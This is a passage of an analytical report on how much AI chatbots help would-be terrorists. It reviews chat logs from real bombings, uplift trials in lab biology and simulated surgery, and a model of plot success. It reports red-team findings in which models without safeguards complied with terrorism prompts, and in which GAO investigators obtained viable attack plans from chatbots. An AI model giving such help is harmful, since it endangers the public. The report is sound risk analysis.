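Chat logs also give a distorted picture of how plotters learned. Livelsberger's phone held ordinary internet searches as well as his chat history, and Wani allegedly watched YouTube as well as asking ChatGPT, but the headlines focused on the chatbots. There is no transcript of whatever Nabi told Wani in person.

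Police got no advance warning from any of the three chatbot logs. They learned of Livelsberger's and Bartkus's questions only after the explosions. Police in Kashmir were already arresting members of the Delhi cell, but had found them by tracing threatening posters. Surveillance of a courier had exposed Najibullah Zazi's questions, but these plotters put theirs to chatbots, so only the companies were in a position to notice them.

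Courts may soon decide what a company must do when it notices a user planning violence. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the attacker's planning well in advance, and British Columbia's government has said it will sue the company for failing to report the activity. If the plaintiffs win, companies will have good reason to report more such activity.

Police would then have to work out which reports came from real plotters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies flagged 100,000 alarming conversations a year and that 50 of them came from people preparing an attack. Officers would have to look into 2,000 conversations for every one that came from a plotter. In 2004 MI5 could not properly cover most of its known targets, even with far fewer leads. Reports would be more useful if they described a pattern, such as the same person returning with technical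 questions over several weeks, rather than a single alarming message.

Investigators could also use logs to answer the question that the three cases leave open. With a plotter's chat history and the remains of his bomb, they can check whether the advice was correct and whether he followed it. In the Palm Springs case, the FBI has the chat records, the contents of the garage and Park's written instructions. It could probably say whether Bartkus built what the AI described, what the instructions described or something he had worked out himself, but no court will ask it to because both men are dead.

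## Trials of machine instruction in hands-on work

Chat logs can show what a plotter asked, but not how far he would have got without the chatbot. A randomised trial can measure that by assigning the chatbot at random. Nobody can ethically run one on bomb-making, but researchers have run trials on laboratory biology and simulated brain surgery, where beginners normally learn beside an expert. The biology trials compare chatbots with the internet, so they measure any gain over learning from texts and videos. The surgical trials compare a machine tutor with a human one, which better tests whether machines can replace trainers.

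### Novices in a real laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

That summer Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial that its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes as the largest and longest in-person trial on the subject. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 76 to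 use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour class on using AI.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Neither group had a trainer, and the organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and taught them only safety. Participants could watch videos and read forums, but they couldn't post questions or message anyone.

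The trial's main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 chatbot users (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 others (6.6 per cent) did so. Chatbot users were 0.79 times as likely to finish (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

That interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them. A panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a chatbot that doubled a novice's odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the chatbots of 2025, but it can't rule out a smaller, useful one.

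The chatbot group did better on easier measures. In growing cells, 69 per cent of chatbot users succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, and the difference was significant. Chatbot users also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four of the tasks, a larger share of the chatbot group completed the step.

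Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that a novice with a chatbot is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that chatbots helped at all at about 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it is probably the best estimate of how much a chatbot helps with practical work.

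More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells with neither a trainer nor a chatbot, although the researchers had expected the task to depend on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to stop people from misusing biology, since basic laboratory skills could be enough for some kinds of misuse. The results for growing cells support their argument, but only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle when people had to do several things correctly.

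### The same kind of novice at a computer

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation where Jia works, ran a study that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments worked on problems from eight sets of biology tests, some with several chatbots and others with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

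Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to over 17 per cent with chatbots, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the chatbot users as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with chatbots beat experts without them on three of the four tests that both groups took.

But chatbots working alone often beat the novices using them. In one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while the assisted novices scored 25 per cent. Novices often failed to get a good answer that was available to them, or to recognise it.

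Participants were also too confident. Chatbot users who said they were completely sure were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the internet group, so chatbots slightly improved people's judgement of their own answers. Still, someone learning to handle explosives alone would be in serious danger if he were wrong half the time when he felt certain.

Chatbots made no difference on one long problem, for which the organisers gave everyone the published paper containing the method they needed. Chatbot users scored 53 per cent, against 58 per cent for the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that chatbots mainly helped people find the right source, which everyone already had for this problem. If so, chatbots may help much less when a learner already has a good manual. This is weak evidence, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions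 for that problem and some of the models refused to help.

### Why success on paper did not carry over

Chatbots multiplied novices' success by about 3.5 in the computer study, but the best estimate for the laboratory study is 1.4. The comparison is rough because the studies had different participants and tasks. Better chatbots can't explain the gap, since both studies used models from the same generation.

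The laboratory participants' reports fit the obvious explanation, a lack of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video shows what the work should look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, chatbot users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Anyone who judges chatbots by reputation, including a militant who has never worked with one, may therefore expect too much of them.

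The other explanation is that the chatbots gave wrong answers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reread the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on assembling DNA, the one task that chatbot users did not complete more often than the internet group. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on paper.

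In the original count, 56 of the 60 chatbot users who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones and then used them. In their last attempts, only 29 were following a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. So the success rate in the practical part was about 41 per cent, not the 21 per cent that the original count implies.

If a chatbot had given all 60 novices a workable plan and they had succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This rough estimate is generous, since the people who found the right plan were probably more capable than the rest. Even so, 35 would have failed. Both wrong advice and a lack of practical skill held the novices back, and better chatbots will fix the advice more readily than the lack of skill.

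Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes that earlier models made, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. Beginners often word their questions badly, so the second improvement may matter as much as the first.

### What newer models have been tested on

The Active Site results were becoming outdated before the eight-week trial ended, because OpenAI and Anthropic each released a stronger model while it was running. No laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have reported results yet.

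The closest recent study is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection. Reflection had novices write a plan for a biological task using either its Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, and an expert graded the plans. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the trial could not measure practical skill. Its baseline also differs from Active Site's, because Reflection was testing what Beam would add for someone who already has another chatbot. That is a reasonable question for a company deciding whether to release a model, but the trial does not show how either model compares with a search engine.

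The trial was also too small to support much of a conclusion. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85 per cent of the group's combined total, so one unusually able participant could have determined the outcome of the comparison. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but these trials are at an early stage.

Other new tests assess the model without a human user. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. Many earlier tests used images that scientists had selected for publication, which tend to be clearer than what a beginner sees. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but still fell short on some kinds of task. This skill matters because trainers spend much of their time working out what went wrong from a disappointing result. The test does not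 measure whether a novice would photograph the right thing or act correctly on the answer.

### Machine and human tutors in simulated surgery

A laboratory at McGill University in Montreal has run several trials that include a human teacher. Medical students remove a simulated brain tumour in virtual reality, using two instruments that respond like real ones. An AI system scores them from minus 1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

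*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which 70 students received feedback from an AI tutor, instruction from a remote expert or no feedback. The AI group performed best, though teaching remotely may have put the human experts at a disadvantage. A follow-up analysis, *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, compared students taught by AI with untaught students and skilled surgeons. It found that the AI tutor had made some measures of efficiency worse, even though it had improved what it was designed to measure.

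Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024) divided 97 students among three groups in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*. One group heard spoken corrections from an AI tutor as they worked, another was taught in person by a senior trainee surgeon, and the third saw only their scores after each attempt. By the fifth practice attempt, the AI group scored 0.33 points higher than the group taught in person (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.49).

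The AI tutor seems to have been about as good as a human one for a single 90-minute session. Its students scored higher, but they had an advantage, because the system that taught them also marked them on the same five measures it had coached them to improve. The human instructors did not know what the measures were. Two experts watched recordings of a harder final task, which students did without help, and did not know who had taught whom. They gave the AI's students 4.30 out of 7 and the surgeons' students 4.11, which was not a significant difference. The AI's own scores for that task did not differ significantly either. The two experts agreed poorly with each other, so their ratings are a weak check.

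Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025) tested combining AI and human instruction in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*. They randomly assigned 88 students to three groups and analysed results from 87. In the first group, the AI tutor spoke its corrections directly. In the second, a trainee surgeon read out exactly the same words when the system detected an error. In the third, a trainee surgeon saw the same error alerts and could explain the problem in his own way.

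| Instruction | Students | Average score on the harder final task |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutor alone | 30 | −0.35 |
| Surgeon reading the AI's words | 29 | −0.32 |
| Surgeon using the AI's data freely | 28 | −0.14 |

Students did best when the surgeon could teach freely, scoring 0.20 points higher than those taught by the AI alone (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34). Having a person read from a script hardly helped on the final task, although it had helped in the last coached practice. Most of the benefit seems to come from adapting the advice to the student. This trial is the clearest experimental case of AI making a trainer more useful.

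The trial has weaknesses, however. One man taught all 28 students in the best group, so he may simply have been a better teacher than the two surgeons who read the script. No group had a surgeon teaching freely without the AI's data, so the trial can't show how much the data added to ordinary teaching. The AI system again did the marking, and one of the researchers has a pending patent on it.

Together, the trials help explain why the AI tutor outperformed human instructors in 2024. Those instructors had to judge by eye, and their students pressed too hard with one instrument. In 2025 the surgeons received the AI's alerts, and in the last coached practice even those who only read its words aloud got better results than the AI. The AI's advantage may therefore have come more from measuring errors than from teaching people to correct them.

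Reviews of this research have limited value because they draw on so few trials. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* pools three trials with 281 students. Most usefully, it reports a 124-student trial by Sun and colleagues that found no significant difference between an AI tutor and a human one. Judging by its participant numbers, the review appears to have counted Giglio's best-performing group, which had a surgeon with AI data, as untaught controls, so its pooled results deserve caution.

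A second review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, concludes that AI should supplement expert teaching, not replace it. It cites a trial in which Yang and colleagues added AI self-assessment to expert tutoring. Students' scores in a practical examination rose, and rose further with each extra AI session, which supports combining the two. But the review also acknowledges that AI did no worse than experts when independent raters judged the students. That result is consistent with AI replacing experts in teaching the narrow skill the simulator covers.

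### What the tutor measured and what a camera can see

Five times a second, the Montreal tutor recorded how students used both instruments, including how much force they applied, and estimated the risks of bleeding and of damage to healthy tissue. It could do this because the instruments were part of the simulator and its developers had trained it on recordings of neurosurgeons and students doing such operations. A text chatbot, by contrast, has none of this information and depends on what the learner reports.

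An assistant that watches through a phone camera could reduce this problem. Unlike a manual or a typed conversation, it could detect an error that the learner had not mentioned and interrupt him before the error became dangerous. Yilmaz and colleagues note that operating theatres already have cameras, and that computer vision systems are starting to track some of what their tutor measured.

Cameras would still miss much of what made the surgical tutor effective. The human instructors in the 2024 trial watched the students work but could not tell how hard they were pressing. An assistant with a camera would face the same limit, and it would also need to know what correct work looks like in that craft. Developers can collect recordings of surgeons but have much less reason to collect examples of skilled militant work, though many general workshop skills appear in ordinary videos.

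The evidence on still pictures is discouraging but old. In the Active Site trial, 60 per cent of chatbot users uploaded images, and those who uploaded more did no better at growing cells. This comparison wasn't randomised, so people who were struggling may have sent more pictures. No published trial seems to have compared a live video assistant with a human instructor at teaching novices manual work. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect cameras to help more with visible mistakes than with those that depend on touch.

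### From volunteers to covert learners

The Active Site trial partly resembles a lone plotter's situation, since its participants were beginners without a teacher. The table shows how the differences between the two might affect the estimate of a chatbot's uplift.

| In the trial | For a covert learner | Trial's likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots without their safety filters | Safeguards may block answers | Uplift too high |
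| Mid-2025 models | Current models | Uplift too low |
| Chatbot available only during sessions | Available at any hour | Uplift too low |
| Equipped laboratory, with materials | Must obtain a place and materials | Unclear |
| Unlimited attempts | Few attempts, each of them risky | Probably too low |

How much the trial overstated uplift depends on how well safeguards work. In the computer study, almost 90 per cent of chatbot users reported no difficulty with safeguards, so the error may be small, at least for the safeguards of 2025.

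The chatbot group succeeded at growing cells in fewer tries, which saves a few days in a laboratory. For someone practising in secret, each try costs money and might injure him or attract the police, so needing fewer tries could decide whether he finishes.

Obtaining materials is harder to assess because the trial supplied everything, including wrong materials for participants to avoid. It therefore skipped a stage at which real plotters often get caught. Forecasters seem to expect much of any laboratory effect to disappear outside the laboratory. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would mean the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak had only doubled.

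Differences in motivation between the volunteers and real plotters could bias the estimate in either direction. The volunteers received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and 128 of the 153 came to at least 35 sessions, a level of reliability few plotters match. But the volunteers had to follow rules that a committed plotter would ignore, such as a ban on studying at home.

The surgical trials are more relevant to organisations, which have instructors whom AI could assist. They suggest that a good trainer with better information about his pupils' errors will teach them more in the same time. But a militant instructor who asks a chatbot for advice gets explanations rather than measurements of his pupils' errors, so he is unlikely to match the Montreal surgeon's gain. The students also learned only one task, in one session. No one tested them weeks later, so the trials provide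 no evidence about whether such skills fade, as Najibullah Zazi's may have done.

A more useful trial would be fairly simple to run with a harmless craft such as joinery. Researchers could randomly assign novices to a manual, a chatbot, a chatbot with a camera, a human instructor, or an instructor and a chatbot together, then have independent judges score their work. After six months, they could bring the same people back, let half of them consult the chatbot again, and see how much skill each group had kept. This would compare using a chatbot in place of an instructor with using both together, on the same scale, which neither the biology trials nor the surgical ones have done.

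## How much uplift the cases allow

The trials give a rough idea of how much a chatbot helps novices with practical work. The number of additional attacks resulting from this help would depend on how often a lack of skill has stopped plotters and on what else they have lacked.

### What each channel supplied

The table compares six methods of learning. Its entries describe what happened in the cases, which was often less than the method could have offered.

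| Channel | Explains | Demonstrates | Watches and corrects | Answers questions | Supplies materials and contacts | Vets and disciplines | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting trainer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Pupils learned, and some became trainers |
| Camp, then solitude | In the camp | In the camp | In the camp, often briefly | Afterwards only by message, if at all | Sometimes money | Before the recruit went home | One of four plots killed people |
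| Manual | Yes | In pictures or video | No | No | No | No | Failures in Germany and Britain, success in Oslo |
| Remote coach | Sometimes | Sometimes, by video | Rarely | Yes | Often | Partly | 89 per cent of plots failed |
| Chatbot alone | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | No | No | Three bombings, all by people with other help or experience |
| Chatbot within an organisation | Yes | Left to the group's specialists | Left to the group's specialists | Yes, through a unit | Left to the organisation | Left to commanders | Reported gains, but 18 deaths in learning one skill |

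The last column can't be used to rank the channels, because visiting trainers taught organisations that were already fighting and could try again after a failure, whereas most plotters in the next four rows had one attempt. The figure for remote coaches comes from the 57 plots Dass studied, and nobody has a comparable figure for manuals or chatbots.

No known bomber exactly fits the label "chatbot alone", but an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter in Vienna comes closer. Police arrested him in April 2025 for planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque, according to *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke's paper on how Islamic State adopts technology. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but investigators found no imminent plot, so his case doesn't show how far a beginner could get.

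In all the cases, chatbots explained and answered questions, whether or not the user belonged to an organisation. ISWAP and JAS had people for the other four jobs, but a lone plotter has to find someone else to do them or go without. The same chatbot is therefore probably more useful to a group that already has specialists, at least for tasks those specialists understand.

Most people who built working bombs had also practised somewhere. Khan had been to camps, Breivik had spent eleven weeks on his farm and Bartkus had built rockets for years. But none of the six jobs separates the successes from the failures. Breivik's bomb worked although he had nobody to correct him, and Shahzad's failed after five days of in-person instruction. Keeping in touch with an expert seems to have helped Khan, but it gave the Americans their lead on Zazi.

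Attacks with knives or vehicles need little teaching, so a chatbot's uplift depends heavily on the kind of attack.

### A ceiling on what skill can add

A bombing succeeds only if the plotter gets through several stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of would-be bombers obtain the money, materials and workplace they need. A fifth of those people have the skill to build a working bomb, two fifths of the ones who do so stay undetected, and half of those carry the attack through. A plotter's chance of success is then

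0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02,

or 20 successful attacks for every 1,000 plotters. Each number is a share of the people who got through the previous stages, so the multiplication still works if, for example, skilled people are also better at hiding.

If chatbots double the share of people with enough skill, from 0.2 to 0.4, and change nothing else, the chance of success doubles to 0.04. If they give every plotter enough skill, the chance of success rises to 0.10. Even then, 900 of the 1,000 plotters would fail, because they would still lack the means, get caught or back out.

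The largest possible gain depends only on the share of plotters who already have the skill. If one in five does, perfect teaching can at most multiply successes by five. Nine in ten people could probably carry out a stabbing without lessons, so teaching could raise successful stabbings by only about 11 per cent. Nasir Ahmad Tawhedi, who was planning a shooting in Oklahoma, was trying to get rifles, and better instruction would not have helped him get them.

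If only one plotter in a hundred could make a weapon, AI could increase the number able to make it at most a hundredfold. The chance of an attack would still be small if few plotters could get the materials. But the possible increase explains why people who find chatbots of little use for ordinary attacks can still worry about biological weapons. CSIS, which takes this view, thinks AI will probably help with particular steps in the near term and that even a small chance of a catastrophe justifies vigilance.

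The Active Site trial suggests a more realistic figure than assuming perfect skill. It estimated that chatbots made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed. If the same held for the skill stage, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 0.020 to about 0.028. The uncertainty in the trial's estimate gives a range from 0.015 to 0.052, so chatbots could also lower the chance of success. The calculation uses laboratory biology as a stand-in for bomb-making, and no one has tested how similar the two are.

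### Perfect advice is not perfect skill

The figure of 0.10 assumes that plotters end up with perfect skill, which would take a perfect trainer and plenty of practice. Perfect advice would achieve less. Rodriguez and colleagues' recount of the trial's DNA task gives an idea of how much less. The success rate there was the product of two parts, the share of chatbot users with a workable plan and the share of those who then succeeded:

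29/60 × 12/29 = 0.48 × 0.41 = 0.20.

The result happens to equal the invented value for skill. Flawless planning advice would raise the first part to 1 but leave the second at 0.41. With skill at 0.41, the chain of stages has a success rate of about 0.04, less than half the rate with perfect skill.

This lower ceiling is approximate. The 0.41 figure is probably too high for the less capable novices, but good advice during the work can help people carry out a plan, so the second part might rise too.

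Thomas Hegghammer's dataset of real plots provides a separate check. If everything a veteran brings only doubles a plot's chance of killing someone, a chatbot that supplies part of the skill should add less. But this is not a firm limit, because veterans may also attract more police attention. If that attention stopped some of their plots, their skill had a larger effect than the doubling suggests.

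### What the ceiling leaves out

These estimates change one stage and hold everything else constant. Chatbots may affect other stages too, and the next table shows some possibilities, again with invented numbers.

| What changes | Means | Skill | Staying undetected | Carrying through | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| Skill doubles | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
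| Skill becomes perfect | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Plotters no longer look for a trainer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Skill doubles, but AI companies report more plotters | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Every stage improves by a tenth | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.029 |

A plotter who asks a chatbot avoids the exposure that led the Americans to Zazi, so he could become more likely to succeed even if he learns only what a person could have taught him. Broekaert and Clarke connect this to a trade-off that Jacob Shapiro describes in *The Terrorists' Dilemma*. Plotters need to communicate to organise an attack, but communicating gives the police evidence, and chatbots may ease that trade-off.

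The gain would shrink if companies noticed plotters and reported them. In the table, better reporting cancels half the benefit of doubled skill. But companies can't report plotting they don't see, including plotting that uses models run outside any company's systems.

Small gains at several stages multiply. If chatbots improved all four stages by 10 per cent, which is within the range Tricia Bacon guessed for some activities, successful attacks would rise by 46 per cent. At 20 per cent they would roughly double, as they would if skill alone doubled. Bacon did not suggest that the gains would reach every stage, and it is hard to see how a chatbot would help much with obtaining materials. But given this arithmetic, Broekaert and Clarke's claim that small efficiencies can compound is more plausible than it sounds.

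The number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try, which the chance of success per plotter doesn't measure. If chatbots doubled that chance and also drew in 500 more plotters for every 1,000, successful attacks would rise from 20 to 60. The newcomers would probably be less capable or less committed than people who would have plotted anyway. If they were half as likely to succeed, the total would be 50.

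Evidence that chatbots create more plotters is thin. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *IRTL Annual Report 2023*, an official British review published in July 2025, identifies seven kinds of terrorist harm that generative AI might cause, and its main recommendation concerns radicalisation by chatbots. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists. She thinks it can move people already on the path to violence along it faster by validating their grievances. That would mostly affect the last stage in the chain, with more plotters going through with their attacks. Companies are also trying to counter radicalisation, and in April 2026 a contractor for OpenAI announced a feature that would offer support to users who show signs of it.

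The chain also treats every success as equal. A more skilled bomber might kill more people, so doubling skill could more than double the deaths. A chatbot could instead reduce deaths if it led someone who would have used a knife to build a bomb that fails.

Organisations need a different calculation because they can keep trying. If a group has a one in five chance of mastering a technique on each try, its chance of mastering it within five tries is 67 per cent. If advice doubles the chance per try, that rises to 92 per cent, an increase of little more than a third, but the average number of tries needed falls by half, from five to 2.5. Chatbots should therefore do more to reduce the time and deaths involved in a persistent group's learning than to change what it eventually learns. This fits what former ISWAP members said about captured weapons, where the clearest gain was less waiting. Drones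 are the possible exception, since members believed they would not have solved that problem without AI.

### Where the experts disagree

The Combating Terrorism Center article of May 2026 makes the fullest sceptical case. It assesses a technology by what it can do for terrorists, how easily they can get it and what effect it has. Chatbots are easy to get almost everywhere with internet access, but the article finds little evidence that their answers lead to new methods of attack. A tool can also look more useful than it is, as chatbots did to the internet group in the Active Site trial.

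Sceptics worry partly that officials will spend limited time and money on imagined AI plots instead of ordinary ones. The article cites earlier panics over cyberterrorism and terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, when real attackers were using knives and vehicles.

Some of the article's evidence is already out of date. It cites Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Two months later, Juelich published interviews in which Boko Haram's commanders had found several needs for it and organised whole units around them. Her study did not measure uplift, so it does not refute the article's main claim, but the article can no longer support that claim by arguing that armed groups have little interest in the technology.

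According to HSToday, Juelich said when the study came out that researchers had significantly underestimated terrorists' adoption of AI, which she called "a present and growing national security threat". In a December 2026 article, she wrote that terrorist groups had long recognised what these systems could do for them while the US government was only slowly waking up. She wants developers to test their safeguards against organised groups that persist after a refusal. Most of her argument concerns how widely and systematically groups use AI, and her interviews support that well. They are weaker evidence that the danger is growing, because a group can use a tool every day and gain little from it.

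Tech Against Terrorism also argues that the problem is already serious, but its tracker has no baseline and its benchmark tests only what the models will write. According to Deutscher Präventionstag, the researchers sent almost 2,500 single-question prompts with no follow-up, and models without safety controls complied with nearly every request.

That design doesn't test the conversational coaching that Adam Hadley fears most. The benchmark could overstate how much a coach adds, because a model that gives a useful first answer may be poor at working out why an attempt failed. It could also understate it, because users can correct a bad first answer by asking again.

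A later test by the same organisation looked worse for the companies. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five models had failed. The July figure was a share of responses, while this one is a share of models, and a model can fail after a limited number of bad answers. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether safeguards had weakened in between.

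CSIS takes a position between these two, as do Broekaert and Clarke, and both start from how terrorist groups have adopted earlier technologies. CSIS says groups are conservative because a failed experiment can expose members, waste scarce money and embarrass the organisation. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade. Groups usually wait until a technology is cheap and widely available, then use it in ways its makers did not expect.

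Chatbots are now cheap and widely available, so this conservatism may do little to delay terrorists' use of them. It more strongly suggests that they will use chatbots to improve familiar attacks. CSIS also concludes that AI may let small groups do things that once took larger organisations and more expertise, although it argues that AI does not replace an organisation. These claims are compatible if the tasks are translation, research and planning, but less so if they include teaching someone to build a bomb.

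Broekaert and Clarke come closest to predicting that chatbots will replace human teachers. They consider it almost certain that more attackers inspired by Islamic State will seek personalised advice from chatbots, and think chatbots may increasingly do the work of remote coaches. Their evidence comes from searches, in five languages, of the public channels on Islamic State supporters' main chat server. Supporters were trying out chatbots for advice on explosives and cyberattacks, but on drones they more often suggested what AI could do than shared anything it had produced. The researchers could not see private chats, where people with real plans would be more likely to talk.

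Islamic State's car bombs became more lethal through trial and error in Iraq and Syria, then got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had been killed. Written knowledge was apparently not enough for the remaining members to keep up the quality. Shortages and pressure from the siege may have contributed, but the decline suggests that a chatbot can't easily replace an experienced workforce. A remote coach would be easier to replace, because coaches mainly provided advice and encouragement, which a chatbot can produce.

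Much of the dispute is about two separate quantities, how often terrorists use chatbots and how much they gain each time. GNET and Vision of Humanity see no new capabilities so far, which is consistent with Juelich's account of widespread use. Yuri Neves, also of Moonshot, told DW that many discussions focus on whether an AI system gives someone information he could not have got otherwise. That is a reasonable test for a single answer, but it doesn't account for the advantages of speed and of not having to contact anyone.

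The more important disagreement is about how long governments should wait for proof. The sceptics would wait for demonstrated uses, since imagined ones have misled officials before. Juelich and Tech Against Terrorism would act now, since the groups are already learning. The estimates above give some support to both. If plotters' skill doubled, the police would face twice as many successful attacks, which would be a serious change, but most plots would still fail for reasons unrelated to chatbots. For ordinary attacks, this favours improving existing police methods for catching plotters over treating AI as a wholly new threat. The case for acting early is stronger for weapons that almost nobody can make at present, because the first proof could be an attack.

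### Arguing from past failures

Militants have had manuals for decades, yet few people without a teacher are known to have built a working bomb. Sceptics can argue from this record that if a chatbot is just a better manual, it should improve results only slightly. But a chatbot can answer questions, which a manual cannot, and that difference matters more for some past failures than for others.

In at least four plots (the 21 July attacks, the German train plot, the 2007 London car bombs and Times Square), the bombers did not learn that their bombs were faulty until they tried to use them. In three others (Zazi, Holbrook's British pair and the Hyderabad cell), the plotters got stuck earlier and knew it. A chatbot could have helped these three most directly, if its safeguards had not prevented it. The bombers in the other four would have had to think to ask whether their work was sound.

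Chatbots might sometimes respond to a user's particular work by prompting him to check something he has not thought about, which no manual can do. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do this for a novice doing hands-on work. If they do it well, some of those four failures are also a poor guide to the future.

Remote coaching is a closer precedent for conversational AI than manuals are, because a coach could answer questions. Most coached plots still failed, but coaches were not always experts, and looking for one exposed many recruits to the police. The record is a better guide to what neither a coach nor a chatbot can do from a distance, such as noticing a mistake that the learner does not report.

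Predictions about terrorists' use of technology have both overstated and understated the threat. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, nobody can yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, despite years of warnings. But many analysts underestimated the threat from drones. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, one of them, later wrote that they had expected terrorists to copy large American drones, which the American air force would shoot down, but groups adapted small commercial ones instead. Vision of Humanity reports that recorded drone strikes rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025, though that figure covers all armed actors, including armies, which account for many of the strikes.

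The article tries to explain this mixed record by distinguishing communication technology from weapons. Terrorists have quickly adopted newspapers, television and social media, but they stick with simple, proven weapons. Chatbots belong to both categories. They spread like a communication technology, because anyone with a phone can use one, but the uplift at issue here is in making and using weapons. The historical pattern therefore predicts rapid adoption, which has already happened, but it is a much weaker guide to how useful chatbots will be to groups that adopt them.

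Early disappointments are also weak evidence. Broekaert and Clarke describe adoption as a sequence in which groups experiment badly, improve through repeated attempts, achieve a breakthrough, and then face countermeasures. If that is right, the first few years would bring modest results whether or not a breakthrough followed. In 2022, when ISWAP was using drones to film and scout, an observer could reasonably have concluded that drones had changed little for the group.

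The evidence is also older than the current models. Most of the use that Juelich's interviewees described dates from 2024, according to ASIS International, and the three bombings and the biology trial date from 2025. Since then the models have improved, and the companies say their safeguards have too. Better models would make a plotter more likely to start from a sound plan, though better safeguards would make him less likely to get one from a chatbot.

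GAO's investigators still got viable plans from four chatbots in spring 2026, so safeguards were still incomplete then. The 1.42 estimate describes mid-2025 models. The figure is probably higher today for someone whose questions the chatbot will answer, but nobody has measured how much higher.
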